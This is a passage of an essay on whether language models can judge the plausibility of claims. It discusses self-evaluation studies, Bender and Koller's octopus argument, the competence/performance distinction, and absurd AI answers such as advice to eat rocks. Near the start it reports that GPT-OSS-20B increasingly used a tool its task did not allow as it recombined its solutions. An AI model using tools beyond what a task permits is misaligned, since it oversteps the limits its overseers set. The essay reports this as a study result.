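Replacing Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge of Qwen's solutions to programming problems also helped, raising the share of correct final answers from 57.0% to 71.6%. GPT-OSS-20B is a stronger model, which probably explains much of the gain. But a Gemma model with about the same bias as Qwen still ranked 14% of the pairs differently, so the two models made partly different mistakes.

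Imperfect self-evaluation can still prevent errors from spreading. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly combined its earlier solutions into new ones. On one programming problem, the model tried to use a tool that the task did not allow in 5.8% of its first solutions and 40% of its final ones. When it scored the solutions after each round and kept only the higher-scoring half, the mistake almost disappeared.

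The strongest model in these self-evaluation tests was Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. It attempted each command-line task eight times, then chose one attempt by comparing summaries of all eight. The success rate of its choices levelled off about 9 percentage points below the share of tasks on which at least one attempt had succeeded. Some errors may not have been visible in the summaries.

For newer models, the study reports only how much a perfect judge would raise their scores, not how well they judge their own attempts. On a harder version of these tasks, having a perfect judge pick the best of five attempts would raise GPT-6 Astra's score by 13.0 points and Claude Fable 5.1's by 20.9.

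### Why the origin of an error matters

A model should generally find it harder to judge its own answers than other people's claims. When it answers from stored knowledge, it tends to write what it finds likely. Its errors are therefore mostly claims it already finds plausible, and it will probably still find them plausible when it checks them. This can be called the selection argument, because answering already filters out most of the claims that the check would reject.

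Suppose a check always rejects "Banana" as the capital of France and rejects "London" 40% of the time. A model that answers from stored knowledge might write "London" 999 times for every "Banana", so the check would catch about 40% of its errors. If the wrong answers came from web pages instead, and half were "Banana", the same check would catch 70%.

An absurd claim copied from a page has not passed through this filter. Writers at The Onion chose the advice about eating rocks because it was absurd, and it conflicts with what a model has learned about rocks and digestion. A model should catch such an error more easily than one of its own, if the check uses that knowledge.

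Several results fit the argument:

- **Errors from other models.** Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between right and wrong. They found that models of every size could judge the answers of smaller models more easily. Smaller models also make cruder mistakes, which would be easier for any judge.
- **Errors of its own.** In Tsui's tests, Qwen2.5-7B repaired 58% of another model's real errors in the harder mathematics problems when they appeared in the user's message. It repaired 6% of its own errors from a different collection, or 12.5% without the two hardest sets of problems. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because a model's own errors come from problems that it has already failed to solve.
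- **Errors of stronger models.** According to research summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. As a model improves, it stops making the errors that are easy to spot, and the remaining ones resist correction.

The bias that Buvanesh and colleagues found is also what we would expect from the argument, because a judge that shares the writer's false assumption will approve the result no matter how often it checks.

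The argument applies to errors in what a model has learned, but it is much weaker for errors that a model makes despite having learned better. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 made false claims, such as that 9,677 is 13 × 745, but usually recognised them as false in a new session. It had made these claims to justify a first word that it had chosen too early, not because it had learned them. The advice to walk to the car wash is a similar error, because the model had the necessary fact and failed to apply it.

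Jokes that a model has absorbed in training are the most worrying case. If it learned a satirical story as news, as some answers in the *Phare* test suggest, it may repeat the story without being shown the source and then approve it on review. Searching the web does not reliably solve this problem. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), models checked claims in reports that they or other models had written, and were better at confirming true claims than at catching false ones. Search results greatly reduced the number of claims the models could not assess but led to more wrong verdicts, partly because some results were irrelevant or of poor quality.

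None of these experiments directly compares absurd claims that a model produced from stored knowledge with equally absurd claims that it copied from a page. Such a test would need people to rate the absurdity of both kinds, and enough sound answers to measure false alarms. Absurd claims from stored knowledge would be hard to collect, because current models seldom produce anything as absurd as the rock advice without a source. The model would also have to check each copied claim with and without the page in its context, since it may approve the rock advice simply because ResFrac's page supports it.

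## The argument that models cannot judge plausibility

Models judge absurd claims well in some experiments and badly in others. Some critics would discount even the good results, because they think that a program built to predict text has nothing to compare a claim with. No critic states the whole argument in quite this form, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. Judging whether a claim is plausible means comparing it with the world.
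2. A language model learns only from text and from people's approval of its answers.
3. Such training cannot give it a usable model of the world.
4. Its apparent judgements of plausibility are therefore echoes of text.

If this is right, a model will reject the advice to eat rocks only if people have written something close enough to the right answer.

### The octopus and the bear

The most careful defence of the idea that text is not enough comes from two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish form, which is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which connects form to something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things that speakers intend to communicate, meaning is a relation

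M ⊆ E × I

made up of pairs (e, i), each with an expression and an intent that it can convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A program that sees only expressions never sees the other half of any pair, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text could teach it the relation.

They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is so good at spotting patterns that it learns to predict one speaker's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, it can send back "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply used to follow similar messages. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some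 sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give much better advice about bears, though they have probably been trained on discussions of the octopus thought experiment.

Other critics, researchers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that chatbots merely predict the next word and are therefore indifferent to truth. They called the output "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk produced without regard for whether it is true. On this view, the term applies even to correct answers. Routledge (2025) replies to them in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*.

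Comments on Google's search errors were more modest. In remarks to The Verge reproduced on the blog beSpacific, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, said that imitating a large amount of human data gets a system to about 80% correct, but that the rest is extremely hard: "You actually need to do some reasoning to decide: is this thing plausible?" In The Independent's *Cats on the moon?*, Melanie Mitchell said that Google's system was not smart enough to notice that the book it cited did not support its claim about Barack Obama. Both were describing weaknesses of existing systems, and neither comment implies that a language model could never judge plausibility.

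### Does plausibility require contact with the world?

The first premise is too strong. People learn much of their general knowledge from one another. For example, almost everyone who thinks swallowing a battery is dangerous learned this from others, not by trying it. A judge of plausibility therefore needs reliable knowledge, but doesn't need to have gained it first-hand.

Routledge compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" makes the sentence true. The comparison also suggests that, just as a compass is unreliable near the magnetic pole, a model will go wrong where people write things they don't believe, as happened with the rock query.

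A sceptic can reply that shared knowledge rests on experience. People who read about the danger of batteries have bitten on something hard and know what choking is like. Bender and Koller add that children do not learn a language from exposure alone. Dutch children who watch German television don't pick up German, and toddlers learn words best when they and an adult attend to the same thing. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a program that has far more text than any child will ever hear and whose task is to recognise bad advice rather than acquire a language.

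### Training on more than text

The second premise does not fit current chatbots. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, and say their argument does not cover systems trained further on tasks such as reading comprehension. They also accept that photographs paired with text could teach a program some meaning.

Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run, and is then asked to run one. They consider this impossible because the code alone does not show what it does when run. However, some of that code consists of unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner able to recognise these tests could work out some of what the code means.

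Today's models get a good deal of such help. Many learn from pictures as well as text. The Tülu 3 models that Kirichenko and colleagues examined also learned from exercises whose answers a program could check, so some of their feedback depended on whether an answer was correct, not just on whether it won approval.

A sceptic can still object that this extra training has little to do with what people should believe, and that people may reward an answer for sounding right. This is a reasonable doubt about how much a model has learned, but a sceptic who raises it is no longer arguing that such learning is impossible in principle.

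### A usable model of the world

Two earlier results are evidence against the third premise. Lepori and colleagues' difference vectors identified possible events even when related words misled the models' predictions, and GPT-4o ignored an enormous drug dose in the *ClashEval* tests. Both results would be surprising if training on text taught a model nothing about which events are possible or which doses are reasonable.

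The sceptic's best reply is that the difference vectors may not be "usable", because they may contribute little to what the network does. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) mostly defend models against unfair tests, but they agree that a feature inside a network may have little effect on its behaviour.

Models may also fail to apply what they learn to new material. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Models score well compared with people when the test resembles their training material, but their scores soon fall when it doesn't. Bender and Koller describe an older example. BERT, a language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added versions of the arguments with one part negated. It had scored well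 by relying on words that happened to go with the right answers.

These failures are a good reason to distrust high scores on familiar tests. They suggest that a model's knowledge of the world has gaps, which is a much weaker claim than saying it has no such knowledge.

### How many doorknobs to swallow

A question that nobody has written about seems to be a good test of whether models only repeat text. The rock question was nearly such a case, except that Google had one page that answered it. Suppose instead that someone asks a model how many doorknobs to swallow each day, which no text has ever discussed, and the model replies "none" and warns about choking.

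This answer shows little more than that the model didn't need an article about doorknobs. Many texts warn people not to swallow coins, batteries and magnets, and "doorknob" appears in the same kinds of sentences as other words for hard household objects. Even the octopus could generalize this way, since Bender and Koller allow that it might treat mangos and nails like coconuts and rope because the words occur in similar contexts. A model might also have learned to answer "none" to any strange question about eating.

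A wrong answer would be just as hard to interpret. Questions about how many of something to take each day usually get a number, because most of them are about things like vitamins or glasses of water. If the model answered "one", a sceptic could say it was echoing those texts. Since echoing can explain either answer, the idea is testable only if the sceptic specifies in advance which texts a model will follow. Michaelov and colleagues tested a precise version, that models favour related words even when the result is impossible, and found that their base models did so.

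Google's AI Overviews have similarly explained invented sayings as if they were real. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a user who searched for the meaning of "you can't lick a badger twice". The overview explained it as an idiom meaning that you can't trick the same person twice. Mark Honeychurch, who tried "Better a skeptic than two geese" for a sceptics' podcast, told RNZ (2025) that the system matches such phrases to the many idioms people have already explained.

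That would explain why the system mistook the phrase for an established idiom. But its interpretation of the badger phrase is also sensible, and a person might well guess the same. The system made sense of a new sentence but, in the same answer, failed to notice that it wasn't an existing saying.

A family of related questions would be more informative than a single one:

| Question | Sensible answer | Would "never swallow household objects" be enough? |
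|---|---|---|
| How many brass doorknobs should I swallow a day? | None | Yes |
| How many chocolate doorknobs can I eat at a party? | A few, as with other chocolate | No, it is too strict |
| Should I swallow a vitamin tablet as big as a doorknob? | No, it would not go down | No, a tablet is not a household object |

To answer all of these questions, and others that a researcher made up afterwards, a model would have to combine what it had learned about materials, sizes and throats. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not keep up a conversation from memory alone, because people always have new things to communicate and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. For the same reason, memory cannot explain why a model keeps answering new questions correctly.

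Millière and Rathkopf make a similar distinction for arithmetic. A network that has learned a general method for addition is competent at it, even if people add differently, whereas a program with a huge table of memorised sums is not, because it fails on any sum missing from the table. Someone could still call the network's answers echoes, but only in the sense that it learned from examples.

On the closest existing test, a set of paired questions by Li and colleagues, the best model did about as well as people. But researchers have to replace such tests regularly because models can learn the published answers.

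### The opposing argument

The case for models also has premises that need checking:

1. Models represent the difference between plausible and absurd claims.
2. They usually give the right verdict on an absurd claim when someone asks.
3. A system that does both has the ability to judge plausibility.
4. When a model gives absurd advice, it has therefore failed to use an ability that it has.

The difference vectors support the first premise. The second premise is likely true, but direct evidence for it is limited because most tests of verification did not use absurd claims.

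The rest of the argument relies on the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when it applies that knowledge. An English speaker who knows the word "swam" but says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error, whereas a person who speaks only English and cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin.

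To avoid debates about whether a program can know anything, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three ways in which a model with that capacity can still fail:

- **Extra demands of the test.** Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or they can compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. The second method often produces better results, because the model doesn't also have to express a judgement about grammar.
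- **Too little computation.** An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few steps of internal computation and "glow sticks" after more.
- **Interference.** A small network learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier continued to disrupt its results until further training removed them.

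If the opposing argument is right, the model probably gave the rock answer because summarising a page overrode what it had learned about rocks. But nobody has shown this by examining the model.

### Telling a lapse from a missing ability

An appeal to competence can excuse any failure, so Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle to see whether the failure disappears. When babies drop their toys, it could mean that they know nothing about gravity, or just that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, because they had expected the objects to fall.

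The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around people do not learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn it.

Some language model failures resemble the babies', such as the blind spot that Tsui reduced by adding the word "Wait". Others are more like Nim's, such as GPT 5.4's poor results on obscure lottery draws, where asking the model to check its answers did not help.

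The test only works if the help doesn't include the answer. The babies learned nothing about gravity from the puppet shows, but telling a model that a couch is too heavy to carry gives it the judgement it was supposed to make. Asking the model to check a claim is in between, because the request supplies no facts but does point to the claim. This can show that the model can judge the claim, but not that it would have noticed the claim without help.

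Researchers should apply the same test to people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether researchers may ignore slips when they assess people but count them when they assess models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it distorts comparisons between people and neural networks. More than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey chose to walk to the car wash, but nobody would conclude that they didn't know the car had to be there.

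*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that passing a single test does not establish an ability, just as failing one does not rule it out.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure a model's competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) equates competence with the probabilities a model gives to strings of words, and performance with its responses to prompts. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) instead measures competence from a model's internal activity. It finds more competence by this measure than in prompted answers, and reports that further training to answer people improved performance without changing competence much.

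The choice between probabilities and difference vectors can decide whether a study finds that models can judge plausibility, since the two measures gave different results for the sentences with misleading related words. A researcher who looked only at probabilities would conclude that the models lacked this ability.

### An ability that needs prompting

Even if models can judge plausibility, the ability may not help users much if models don't use it while answering. Someone who reads that geologists recommend eating a rock a day isn't helped if the model would have rejected the claim only when asked.

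This is a serious objection to relying on a model as it is, but it still matters to developers whether the model lacks the ability to judge plausibility or just doesn't use it. They can have a system ask the model to check every answer before showing it, though this will raise some false alarms. The extra request would achieve nothing if the model could not judge the claims at all.

Developers can also train a model to use what it has learned. Firestone gives an example from image recognition. When researchers showed neural networks a cat with the texture of elephant skin, most networks classified it as an elephant, whereas people go by shape. The researchers then trained networks on images in which texture no longer indicated the object, and the networks began to go by shape too. Firestone concludes that the networks had already been capable of this, but their earlier training had not required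 it. The new training could equally have given them the ability.

Tsui's training experiment is better evidence of an unused ability, because the model improved at correcting its own mathematical errors after training that contained hardly any new mathematics.

### Whether a verdict needs reasons

Marcus's remark about reasoning raises the question of whether correct verdicts are enough. A model can reach a correct verdict for bad reasons, as Perplexity's Sonar did when it gave an argument about pollution for driving to the car wash.

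*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a performance is competent only if relevant properties cause it and irrelevant ones do not affect it. A judgement about swallowing doorknobs should change if the doorknob is made of chocolate, but not if it is green or if someone rewords the question. The older models that Kauf and colleagues tested were often affected by irrelevant properties, while the best recent models did well at responding to relevant ones in Li and colleagues' paired questions.

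A model can meet this standard without writing down its reasons. Written reasons can misrepresent what produced an answer, as in the experiments with planted errors. People also reject the rock advice immediately and think of teeth and stomachs only when someone asks why. Requiring a written argument before every judgement would rule out many sound human ones.

To judge plausibility, a model's verdict must depend on the relevant facts, but the model need not reach it the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot be general enough to count as real competence. The most direct test would be to remove a model's plausibility signal and see whether its verdicts change.

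### Facts and words

That experiment concerns a factual disagreement, as do tests of whether models can handle new absurd questions alongside similar sensible ones, and of how often they object to a claim without being asked. If sceptics are right, models should do steadily worse as questions become less like anything people have written, whereas if their opponents are right, models should still do well on such questions once researchers remove the obstacles. The results so far contradict the extreme versions of both positions, because models have learned something general about which claims are plausible but often fail to apply it.

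Other disagreements are about definitions. Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering what a speaker intended to communicate. A model could sort absurd claims from sensible ones without understanding them in this sense. Bender and Koller also accept that BERT had probably learned a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning.

Bender and Koller take a similar view of translation. Some systems learn to translate using separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. A sceptic could respond in the same way to a model that judged plausibility reliably. The sceptic could still claim that models lack understanding, but this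 would no longer be a reason to expect them to judge plausibility badly.

The dispute over "bullshit" is also partly about how to define the word, and the choice of definition doesn't change a search engine's error rate. Routledge argues that Frankfurt's term requires an ulterior motive, which chatbots lack, and that an actor rehearsing lines doesn't care whether they are true but isn't producing bullshit.

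Whether an answer is correct can depend on how "correct" is defined. Sarkar (2025) argues in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* that the rock answer was correct in one sense, because the people who asked already knew the truth and wanted something absurd to share. That may well be true of most people who tried the query after it became famous. Sarkar accepts that the answer was wrong in the ordinary sense, and that absurd answers can mislead people who don't know enough to recognise them.
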